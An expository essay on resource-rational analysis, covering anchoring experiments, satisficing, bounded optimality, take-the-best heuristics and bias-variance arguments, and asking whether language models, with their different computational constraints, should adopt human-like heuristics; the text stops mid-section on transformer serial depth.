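# Resource-rational analysis and the heuristics that artificial agents adopt

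## What resource-rational analysis is

Resource-rational analysis is a method in cognitive science for explaining why people think the way they do. A researcher describes a problem that minds face, then works out which way of thinking best balances good results against the mental effort it takes. If people think roughly that way, the calculation offers a reason why. The method draws on economics, psychology and artificial intelligence, and *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the fullest account of it.

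Most work in resource-rational analysis concerns heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a decision procedure that ignores some information or skips some computation. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as probability theory. Psychologists have reported dozens of biases since the 1970s and usually explain them as effects of heuristics. Researchers use resource-rational analysis to judge whether a heuristic was worth using despite the biases it caused. They can also apply it to artificial agents, which are programs that take in information and select an output or an action. Computation uses resources in these programs too, though not the same resources as in a brain.

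### Anchoring, by two standards

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage, and the median estimate was higher when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number already in mind, the anchor, and adjust it using what they know, but stop adjusting too early. People can also supply the anchor themselves. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many Americans recall 212°F and work downwards from there.

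By the standard of probability theory, the wheel's influence is a mistake, since a random number carries no information about the United Nations. But probability theory ignores the time and computation that reasoning takes. The computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Lieder (2017) points out in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that reasoning exactly through one everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take more computation than a person can do in a lifetime. So people have to stop adjusting at some point, and it is sensible to stop when the time another adjustment would take outweighs the error it would remove. At that point, the estimate often still leans toward the anchor.

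If that account is right, the size of the bias should depend on how heavily time and error are penalized. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by varying the two penalties separately. Participants saw examples of when a commuter's bus had left and then predicted further departures, earning up to 100 points per prediction. Some rounds deducted 30 points for every second of thought, and some deducted 10 for every unit of error. The first experiment (24 people, after exclusions) supplied no anchor, so the researchers inferred one from the pattern of answers. In the second (43 people), a question before each prediction supplied the anchor. The figures below show how far people moved from the anchor toward the true value, with 95% confidence intervals extending 5 to 11 percentage points either side.

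| What cost points | Self-generated anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted most when only error cost them and least when only time did, with the other two conditions in between, as the cost account predicts. The second column matters because earlier experiments had mostly found that financial incentives did not reduce the effect of a supplied anchor. As Lieder recounts, some psychologists had concluded that supplied anchors work in a different way, such as by bringing to mind facts that agree with them. But the effect of time cost is weaker in that column, and the intervals for "neither" and "time only" overlap.

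The differences between rows are better evidence than the percentages themselves, because buses are partly unpredictable and even a perfect forecaster would score below 100% against actual departures. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels each of time cost and error cost, the experiments cannot distinguish a smooth trade-off from a switch between one fast and one slow way of estimating. The experiments do support the narrower claim that anchoring responds to both costs in the predicted directions.

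### From satisficing to bounded optimality

The idea that a good decision must fit the decider's limits goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options, has a stable order of preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in any complex choice.

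Simon's replacement was satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller never has to rank all the offers, most of which have not arrived yet. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching only for clearly won positions, he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

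Simon worked out how high the threshold should be in the house-selling example. The best price to hold out for today equals the amount the seller can expect by refusing today and choosing well afterwards, and one can calculate it by working backwards from the last possible day. But the calculation needs the probabilities of all future offers, which is far more than the seller needs to use the threshold once it is set. Simon's realistic seller starts high and adjusts as offers come in. Satisficing was therefore a good description of behaviour, but it came with no general account of when it is the best thing to do. Simon did make one remark that later work relied on, that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism." Limits on memory or speed are then facts to adapt to, as conditions outside the organism are.

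In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, which explains cognition through the environment to which it is adapted. It has six steps: specify the goals of the cognitive system, model its environment, make minimal assumptions about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare that behaviour with the experimental literature, and revise the analysis if the predictions are wrong. The method has worked well for biases that arise because the laboratory differs from the world people are used to, and researchers have explained the gambler's fallacy and confirmation bias this way. Because the third step assumes almost no computational limits, the method explains little about biases that come from those limits.

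Artificial intelligence researchers had meanwhile met the same problem in their machines. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed weighing the benefit of further computation against the loss from acting on a partial result. Eight years later Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They first criticized the existing ideals. A chess program that would eventually find the right move can take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock, and no program plays perfectly under tournament rules.

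Their alternative, bounded optimality, is a property of programs. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. In symbols,

l_opt = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, **E**)

where M is the machine, L is the set of programs M can run, **E** is the range of environments the machine will meet (with their probabilities), and V is the average value that program l achieves there. "Argmax" means "whichever choice makes the following quantity largest". Since a machine has finitely many programs, at least one of them always meets the standard. Russell and Subramanian call it a "machine-dependent standard", so that changing the machine can change which program is best.

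One of their theorems shows how this leads to shortcuts. Suppose a machine has a stock of decision procedures, each with an expected quality q and a running time t, and each unit of time lowers the score by c. The best program is the single procedure with the largest q − c·t. For example, a rough rule might earn 60 points in one second and a careful one 90 points in ten. If each second subtracts one point, the careful rule scores higher, 80 to 59. If each second subtracts five, the rough rule scores higher, 55 to 40. Above about 3.3 points per second, a designer should install the rough rule, even though it is still less accurate.

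### The equation, and who solves it

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. Their first definition covers a whole life: the resource-rational mind is the one, among all the minds a human brain could support, that leads to the best expected life history. No one can compute that, so they divide life into episodes, each a single judgment or decision, and charge every episode for the time and capacity it takes from later ones. This gives their Equation 3, which in simple form is

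h⋆ = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] )

The symbols mean the following.

- h is a heuristic, and H is the set of heuristics that the brain in question can execute. Lieder and Griffiths suppose, for example, that counting and recalling are available as elementary operations and that applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, is not.
- h⋆ is the winner, the resource-rational heuristic.
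- "Result" is the judgment, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces, and u, for utility, is how good that result is for the agent.
- E[…] is an expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the environment, the brain, the heuristic and the starting state, which comprises what the agent has observed and what it already believes.
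- t is how long the heuristic runs, ρ (rho) is how much cognitive resource it uses or blocks while running, and λ (lambda) is the opportunity cost of one unit of resource for one unit of time.

Opportunity cost is the value of what the agent gives up. A minute spent comparing brands of toothpaste costs no money, but the attention could have gone elsewhere, and λ measures what that attention was worth. That value is higher for a surgeon mid-operation than for someone in a waiting room, so the same person may do well to use different heuristics in the two places. It also need not fall to zero when an experimenter stops charging for time, because participants still have other things to do. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* gives a shorter version for choosing among strategies: expected reward, minus the opportunity cost per unit of time multiplied by the expected time. This is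 the q − c·t rule with averages in place of fixed numbers.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that people almost never solve Equation 3 themselves. People mostly have the solution already, often as a simple rule, through evolution, childhood development and learning. The researcher solves the equation to predict that rule. This is their answer to the objection that solving Equation 3 looks harder than the original problem, because people would have to decide how long to spend finding the ideal amount of thought, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Russell and Subramanian had raised the same difficulty against agents that try to optimise their own deliberation afresh at every decision. The answer rests on the substantive assumption that selection or learning was strong enough, and went on for long enough, to find a good rule.

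Equation 3 also assumes that the whole environment is known, with all its outcomes and their probabilities. No process of adaptation has that. Equation 4 therefore replaces the true environment with the information i that the agent has obtained about it, through its own experience, through other people and through evolution:

h⋆ = argmax over h in H of E over environments, given i, of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] )

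The new outer average is over all the environments the agent might be in, weighted by how likely each is given i. The best heuristic is now the one that does best on average across environments consistent with past experience, and it may do badly in the one the agent actually faces. The wheel of fortune is an example. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 65 usually has a reason for mentioning 65, so it is sensible to treat the number as a hint. Participants bring this habit from a lifetime of conversations to a laboratory where the number is random.

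That gives two explanations for one bias, the effort of adjusting and the habits of conversation, and the equations allow both. Lieder and Griffiths add that the processes of adaptation are themselves limited, so we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational even by the looser standard. They also propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a violation of resource rationality. The older definition, a departure from probability theory, is more practical because researchers can already measure such departures, but they can't determine departures from Equation 4 until they agree on the computational costs.

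### The five steps

Lieder and Griffiths lay the method out as a sequence, which anchoring illustrates.

1. Describe the function of some aspect of cognition as a problem with a solution. For anchoring, the problem is to estimate an unknown quantity from what one knows.
2. Posit the class of algorithms the mind might use to approximate the solution, what those algorithms cost, and what greater accuracy is worth. Here the class consists of procedures that start from a first guess and adjust it repeatedly, each adjustment taking time.
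3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off, using Equation 3 or 4. For estimation this means finding the number of adjustments with the smallest sum of error cost and time cost. The number is often small enough for the anchor to leave a trace.
4. Test the resulting predictions against data, as the bus experiments did.
5. Where the predictions fail, refine the description of the problem or the assumed costs and limits, then either repeat the process or stop, if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

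The second step is the main departure from Anderson, whose analysis kept assumptions about computational limits to a minimum. A careless analyst can do the most damage here by choosing whatever limits make the observed behaviour optimal. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring the limits independently where possible, and otherwise judging a model by how well it predicts things it was not designed to capture.

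### Language models and the question for machines

Applying these steps to a language model requires a few terms. A language model is a neural network, a layered system of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a forward pass, the input runs once through all the layers, producing a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes. The context window is the text the model can draw on directly when it produces the next token.

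A forward pass performs many calculations in parallel, or at the same time. Calculations that need the output of an earlier one must run serially, and the number of layers limits how many of these serial steps fit into one pass. A model can therefore process thousands of words at once but still have too few layers to carry out a long chain of dependent steps before it has to produce a token.

Training sets a model's weights. It normally begins with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by people, through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs. A human rater, another model, or an automatic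 check (for example, that a sum is correct) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Many recent models also write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each reasoning token requires another forward pass, which can build on the tokens already written, so reasoning tokens give the model extra serial steps but take more time and money. Metareasoning is deciding how, and for how long, to think about a problem. For a model, much of it is deciding how many reasoning tokens to use.

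Much of this fits the equations. H becomes the set of procedures that a given network can carry out in the forward passes available to it. Training takes the place of evolution and learning in people, and the information i in Equation 4 becomes the training data and rewards. The cost term fits less neatly. In the usual designs, a forward pass takes the same computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so a model saves no computation during pretraining by putting less effort into a prediction. The network's size limits what it can do, but there is no added penalty for using its capacity. A penalty that grows with the amount of thinking appears only with reasoning tokens, and only if the training or the user imposes one. Pretraining also adds a source of bias unrelated to how much computation the model uses. People who anchor write text that shows anchoring, and a network that has learned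 to predict that text may reproduce the bias.

The formula is not specific to humans. Horvitz, in *Bounded optimality*, observes that different constraints on a reasoning system define different classes of bounded optimality, as the example of two rules with different running times showed. A person has a small working memory and slow neurons, and time spent thinking is lost to other things. A language model may have a whole book in its context window but have to write out every extra serial step. If heuristics are adaptations to constraints, agents with such different constraints should often arrive at different heuristics, and a bias that people and language models share needs a separate explanation.

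## Describing the problem the agent was shaped to solve

The first step of the analysis is to specify the agent's goal and its environment, meaning the distribution of problems, data and rewards that shaped it through evolution, learning or training. This has to come before considering the effort of thinking, because some heuristics work well for reasons unrelated to that effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have built a research programme on this point, called ecological rationality, which judges a heuristic by how well it fits the structure of the environment where an agent uses it.

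### Take-the-best

Their best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. The judge knows some yes-or-no facts, called cues, about each city and does the following.

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that one city has it and the other doesn't.
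3. Choose the city that has it.

The validity of a cue is the proportion of correct answers it gives, counting only the pairs where it discriminates:

v = correct inferences using the cue / possible inferences using the cue

Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of cities, only one city has a top-league football team, and that this city is the larger one in 90 of the pairs. The cue "has a top-league team" then has a validity of 0.90. Here is an invented pair with three such cues.

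| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league football team | 0.90 | yes | no |
| State capital | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |

Someone using take-the-best picks City A after checking only the first of three cues. If both cities had a team, the search would move on to "state capital" and end with City B. Tallying, a rival heuristic, counts the cues favouring each city and ignores their validities, so it picks City B, two cues to one.

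Whether City A is the better answer depends on how the cues relate to each other. If they are independent once we know which city is larger, we can turn each validity into odds, v/(1 − v), and multiply. The football team gives odds of 9 to 1 for City A. The other two cues give 3 to 1 and 7 to 3 for City B, which multiply to 7 to 1. Together, the cues favour City A by 9 to 7, so looking at the other two would not have changed the choice. If the football cue had a validity of 0.80, its odds would be 4 to 1, the full evidence would favour City B by 7 to 4, and take-the-best would give the worse answer.

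In their review of this research, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the general condition. With independent cues, take-the-best is optimal when, for every cue i in the order of validity,

log(o_i) > sum of log(o_k) over all later cues k

where o_i is the odds for cue i. Each cue must outweigh everything after it combined. In an environment like that, a judge loses nothing by stopping early.

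### When simple rules predict better

More surprisingly, a heuristic can predict well even when the cues it ignores carry information. The usual way to use all the information is multiple linear regression, which chooses a weight for every cue to best fit the known cases, taking account of how the cues overlap. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods in 20 studies, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest (cross-validation). Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases tallying and take-the-best were both more accurate on average. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7.

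The difference in accuracy between simple heuristics and regression can be small. Whitmore (2021), in *Reproducing Results*, reports that regression, take-the-best and Dawes's rule, a form of tallying, all scored 74% on the populations of 83 German cities when the models had seen every city. When Czerlinski and colleagues fitted the models to random halves of the cities and tested them on the other halves, take-the-best beat regression by 72.2% to 71.9%. A judge who ignores most of the facts loses remarkably little accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, and experienced ones expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

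Nick Chater and colleagues then tested take-the-best against stronger competitors on the city problem, including a small neural network and a method that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat these when the training examples covered up to 40% of the cities, and did worse when they covered more. Henry Brighton later noticed that the models had been tested partly on the same cities they were trained on, which favours methods that memorize. With proper cross-validation, take-the-best beat the other methods at every sample size. The networks and dataset were small by today's standards, so the result doesn't carry over to modern networks trained on vast amounts of data.

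### Bias, variance and a burglar's address

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If we draw many samples of the same size from the same source and fit a prediction method to each, bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A method that always misses by 2 km in the same direction has a squared error of 4 km², so it is better to use than a method that is right on average but scatters enough to have a mean squared error of 9 km². Statistical bias is different from cognitive bias, though a heuristic with a strong statistical bias will often produce a cognitive one.

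*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two methods of predicting where a burglar lives, using 15 burglaries that one man committed in Baltimore County while living at one address. One method averages the locations. The other estimates the probability that he lives in each square of the map, using the finding that burglaries become rarer with distance from home. Given all 15 locations, the probability method is almost exactly right and the average is about 1.5 km off. Given fewer than nine, the average is closer. The average has high bias at every sample size, because this burglar did not live in the middle of his crimes, but its predictions vary little from one sample to the next. The probability method loses its bias as the crimes accumulate, but until then its predictions vary widely. One burglar is too little evidence to decide which method police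 should use, but the case shows that the ranking can depend on the amount of data.

Take-the-best keeps variance down in a similar way. It needs only an order of cues and estimates each cue's validity separately. A more thorough version estimates each cue's validity only on the pairs that earlier cues failed to settle. This takes more computation and fits the known cases better, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same data. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two artificial environments. Take-the-best did better where the cues were all as strongly related to the answer as possible and differed in how often they discriminated, and worse where the cues were uncorrelated and each outweighed all those after it. It had no bias in either environment, and nearly all of the difference between the versions came from variance.

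Mathematical results favour take-the-best in the second environment, but they don't guarantee that it predicts well from a limited sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton generally expect simple rules to do best when observations are few or noisy, because variance is then the larger part of the error.

### The Bayesian reply

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics can beat regression but deny that discarding information is what makes heuristics good. They place heuristics and regression on one scale using Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner combines a prior (what it believes before seeing the data) with the data.

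Ordinary regression has in effect no prior, so it takes its weights from the data even when there are very few data. A common remedy, ridge regression, picks the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X holds the cues for the known cases and y holds the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit those cases, and the second penalizes large weights, with θ setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty is mathematically the same as a prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the reasoner already knows which way each cue points, for example that having a football team is never evidence that a city is smaller.

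As θ grows, all the weights shrink toward zero and their ratios approach one. Weights of 6 and 2 might become 0.11 and 0.10. A choice between two options depends only on the ratios, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is tallying. At that point the prior is so strong that the data have no influence. A different prior, which plays down the correlations between cues, turns regression into take-the-best in the limit, provided the reasoner also decides by the single strongest cue.

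Models between the two ends of each scale use all the data but give them less than full weight. Parpart and colleagues tested these models on the same 20 datasets, and a prior of intermediate strength gave the best accuracy in all 20. They also found that the heuristics' advantage over regression depended on conditions. In a house-price dataset, take-the-best was more accurate than regression with 20 training cases but less accurate with 100. When the researchers supplied both methods with the direction of each cue, regression beat tallying. Part of tallying's earlier advantage therefore came from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong.

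The two sides disagree mainly about where the right prior comes from. Both accept that a Bayesian reasoner whose prior matches the environment can't do better by ignoring data. But the best strength of the prior varies with the environment, and finding it takes knowledge that the agent may not have. Brighton argues that in much of the natural and social world, no one can assign probabilities to the possibilities. "Optimal" then has no clear meaning, so we should judge a method by whether it predicts better than the available alternatives. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a practical compromise. The method first fits a heuristic such as take-the-best, then runs a regression that penalizes weights for moving away from the heuristic's, so the heuristic serves as a prior that the data can overrule.

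For studying agents with different hardware, I think the reply by Parpart and colleagues is right about what an unlimited reasoner would do but leaves open what a limited one should do. They say that intermediate models might be too demanding for a brain, in which case heuristics would approximate those models with less computation.

### A test that removes the cost of thinking

From this dispute we can predict that free computation would remove the need for some heuristics but not others. In anchoring, an agent that could adjust its estimate for free should keep adjusting until the anchor has no effect. Take-the-best would keep its advantage over regression on scarce data, because that advantage comes from low variance, and free computation does not reduce variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton state that where less information gives better accuracy, a mind would gain nothing from a complex strategy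 even if thinking were free.

Investment offers an example in which computing power was plentiful. A study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the rule "divide the money equally among the N options" with 14 optimizing models on seven investment problems. The models estimated their parameters from ten years of stock data and then predicted the next month. Equal division uses no data. On two measures of risk-adjusted return, it ranked first and fifth among the 15 strategies, and none of the optimizing models consistently earned better returns. More computing power would not have helped the models much, because they had too little data.

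The Bayesian reply changes the prediction slightly, and the prediction depends on what the set H in Equation 3 contains. If an agent can run only take-the-best or ordinary regression, it should choose take-the-best when data are scarce, even if computation carries no penalty. If it can also run the intermediate models, it should use those. Its choices would then resemble those of take-the-best while data are scarce and diverge from them as data accumulate. By contrast, an agent that uses take-the-best to save effort has a reason to keep using it however many examples it has seen.

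This gives a first test for whether different kinds of hardware will converge on the same heuristics. A heuristic that helps because data are scarce or noisy should appear in both people and machines if they face the same scarcity or noise. If it helps only because it saves computation, it should appear in a machine only when the machine faces similar limits on computation. Language models have seen far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they are hardly short of data on common subjects. But a model that has to judge from five examples in its context window is as short of data as a person would be, unless its training supplies a good prior.

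### Animals with the same problem

Animals use rules of thumb too, and Gigerenzer and Brighton describe several. To judge the size of a possible nest, an ant runs around inside it on an irregular path, leaving a scent trail. It later returns, takes a different path and judges the size by how often it crosses the old trail. In one study, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in nests half the size, close to the factor of two expected from geometry. A peahen inspects only three or four of the displaying peacocks and chooses the one with the most eyespots.

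Red deer stags come closest to using take-the-best. A challenger first compares roars with the stag that holds the females. If that doesn't settle it, the two walk side by side, and they fight only if that fails too. Like take-the-best, the stags stop at the first contest that discriminates between them. But they go from the easiest cue to obtain to the hardest, and the most valid cue, fighting, comes last instead of first.

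The gaze heuristic is the most useful case for convergence. A baseball player catching a high ball can fix his gaze on it and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. He will arrive where the ball lands without calculating its path from speed, wind and spin. Bats, birds and dragonflies keep a constant optical angle to their prey, and dogs do the same with a Frisbee. A dragonfly's nervous system is very different from a dog's, so the geometry of interception explains the shared rule better than any detail of their nervous systems.

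None of these cases separates the effect of the environment from the effect of the cost of computation, because the animals all have slow neurons and little time. The peahen may keep her search short more to limit walking and risk than to limit thought. But the cases do show that quite different nervous systems can arrive at the same solution to the same problem.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a related proposal, that artificial networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn more tasks. It argues that this happens even when one network learns from images and another from text, because both describe the same world. Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items different networks treat as similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where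 1 is perfect, and the paper leaves open how to interpret that score. People also took the pictures and wrote the text, so the agreement may partly reflect what people choose to record. Even perfect agreement would not establish a shared heuristic, since two networks could represent cities identically while one compares them on a single cue and the other on all of them.

### Predicting text, then earning reward

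A language model's goal is easier to write down than an animal's because developers choose it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend starting with that goal. Researchers know what the training algorithm adjusted the model's billions of weights to do, even though they don't understand what those weights compute.

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce a penalty on each token, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The model can therefore reduce its penalty by learning how common each continuation is and anything else that helps it predict the next token, including facts about the events the text describes.

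R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues worked out a consequence of this goal in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression is another name for predicting each token from those before it. They argued that three things define a language model's problem: the training task, the distribution of training text and the architecture. From this they predicted that a model would be more accurate when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where the answer follows strictly from the question. Bayes' theorem shows why:

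P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is the prior probability of the answer text. Suppose a list contains 29 letters, and the network's imperfect count favours 29 over 30 by 5 to 1. If "30" is ten times as common as "29" in similar text, the product is twice as large for 30, and the model answers incorrectly. With a perfect count, the prior would make no difference.

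The experiments agreed with the prediction. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. A person counting one letter at a time would find 29 about as easy as 30. The model errs because it favors probable answers, which is sensible when evidence is uncertain, but a more careful procedure would remove the uncertainty in these tasks.

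Reinforcement learning changes the problem. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the answer's frequency in human text no longer matters. Reasoning tokens also let the model count or decode step by step, which should make the evidence sharper and the prior less important. But reinforcement learning starts from the weights that pretraining produced.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on four tasks: decoding ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the words before them, and reversing lists. The model often did better than earlier ones, especially at swapping words, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the cipher task, accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write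 more tokens when the answer was improbable. This is consistent with the idea that unusual answers need more serial work, but it is unclear from the experiment whether the remaining errors came from too little work or from habits left by pretraining. The strength of the effect may also differ in later models.

Developers also rarely rely on reward alone after pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with both large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Much of the fine-tuning data came from earlier stages of the same process. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) warns that DeepSeek probably filtered these data heavily, and corrected some of them afterwards, to bring out particular patterns of reasoning. If R1 reasons in a human-like way, that may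 be because such reasoning helped it earn reward, or because its developers selected examples that already had it. An analyst who describes R1's problem as "get the right answer" leaves out the fine-tuning data, which were also part of R1's environment and about which outsiders know few details.

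## Pricing memory, parallel computation and serial time

Once the agent's problem is clear, the analyst lists the operations the agent can carry out and the resources each one uses. The set H and the cost term in Equation 3 represent these. For people, the analyst can draw on psychologists' measurements, such as how many items someone can keep in mind. For a machine, the operations and the resources they use depend on its hardware and training. An analyst who assumes human limits will predict human shortcuts whether or not the machine's own limits favor them.

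### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes the character of human thinking to three limits: people have little time, one brain each to compute with, and no direct way to transfer its contents to others.

For people, limited time mostly means limited data. Even a very long life holds fewer than a million hours of experience, and people had to learn some things, such as how to recognize a tiger, from few examples in order to survive. They therefore depend on inductive biases, which are anything besides the data that influences what a learner concludes. Developers can often get more data instead. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players, trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud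 without stopping.

Griffiths thinks people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. An agent with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal and would not need subgoals. Go experts have called some moves by recent programs alien because they could not work out the moves' purpose. The programs had chosen those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

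His other example is the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorize a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences, pass through subgoals such as finishing one side, and need around 50 moves. Mathematicians using a great deal of computing time have shown that no position needs more than 20. The shortest solutions have little structure, whereas the human method fits in a short booklet.

Both examples slightly understate the machines' computational limits. No Go program can search every line to the end of the game, so AlphaGo also relied on estimates of who was winning. Griffiths describes the cube's shortest solutions as stored in a gigantic lookup table, but the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and the proof did not require storing a shortest path for each. The machines' limits were still much looser than a person's, and different strategies suited them.

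Of the limits on human cognition, machines escape the limit on communication most completely. People work around it through teaching, writing and language, which are slow and lose detail, whereas a developer can copy a network's weights to another computer exactly. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can transfer its data to another instance of itself. Copies can also gather experience in parallel and pool it. However, developers cannot simply merge the weights of two networks with different designs, and what a language model picks up during a conversation stays in its context window unless developers train on it later.

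Limits on time, computation and communication make each other worse. Someone short of time cannot make up for a slow brain by thinking longer, and someone who cannot share thoughts directly has trouble getting other people to share the computation.

Griffiths concludes that we should want AI systems to have human-like properties "when they face the same constraints as humans". Few machines face all three limits at once. His example of one that would is a space probe, which has to act on its own with little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth. Other machines share one limit with us. Software that adapts to a new user has few examples of what that user wants, and a self-driving car has limited time to decide. On this argument, shared constraints lead to shared behaviour, but a machine that behaves like a person may not share our constraints, since it may simply have copied people's text.

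By 2026 Griffiths was making the same argument with a somewhat different emphasis. His university page, *Tom Griffiths*, still lists the three limits. On the podcast Mindscape in February 2026, he said that a child learns to use language in five years, while a language model's training text is equivalent to 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous speech. He repeated that an agent with infinite cognitive resources would never need to set goals. But he also emphasized the training objective, saying that a system built to predict the next token should find different solutions from a mind that evolved for other problems. He added that more human-like inductive biases would push AI systems toward human-like solutions, which he called both a plus and a minus because people are bad at many things. Resources are then one of several sources of difference, and isolating their effect requires knowing what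 resources each agent has.

### A brain beside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process all their input tokens in parallel, one layer after another. The table compares a human brain with DeepSeek's R1, a transformer released in January 2025 whose design is public. The brain figures are common rough estimates, and the R1 figures come from what DeepSeek and its chip supplier have published.

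| Resource | Human brain | R1, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in immediate use | About four items in working memory | Up to 128,000 tokens in the context window |
| Speed of one step | A few milliseconds for a neuron to respond | About 50 milliseconds per token written, roughly one per layer |
| Parallel width | About 86 billion neurons | About 37 billion weights in use for each token, with all the tokens of a prompt processed together |
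| Serial depth | Grows with time, because signals loop back | 61 layers per forward pass |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Up to 700 watts for each of many chips, shared among many users |
| Copying what it has learned | Partial and slow, through language and teaching | Exact, by copying a file |

The units differ across each row, since neurons and weights are different things and one item in working memory can be a whole familiar phrase. It is safer to look within each column for the scarcest resource. For a person this is working memory, and for R1 it is depth, because the network has 61 layers in which to compute each token. Some other 2025 models accepted a million tokens, so their contrast with human memory is even larger. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their layer counts.

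Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, contrasts the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. By his rough figures, Kasparov considered perhaps three moves a second on the energy of a light bulb, while Deep Blue evaluated something like 100,000. IBM put Deep Blue's rate at about 200 million positions a second, so Griffiths's number is far too low, but the correction strengthens his point. A player who can consider only three moves a second has to choose them very selectively. A language model differs from both players. It does an enormous amount of computation in each pass, but at R1's speed it writes only about 20 tokens a second, and a long calculation has to proceed through those tokens.

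### Why one pass allows a fixed number of steps

Within a transformer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. In a simplified form of the definition that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use, the new state of token i is

h_i(new) = f( sum over j ≤ i of w_ij · v(h_j), h_i )

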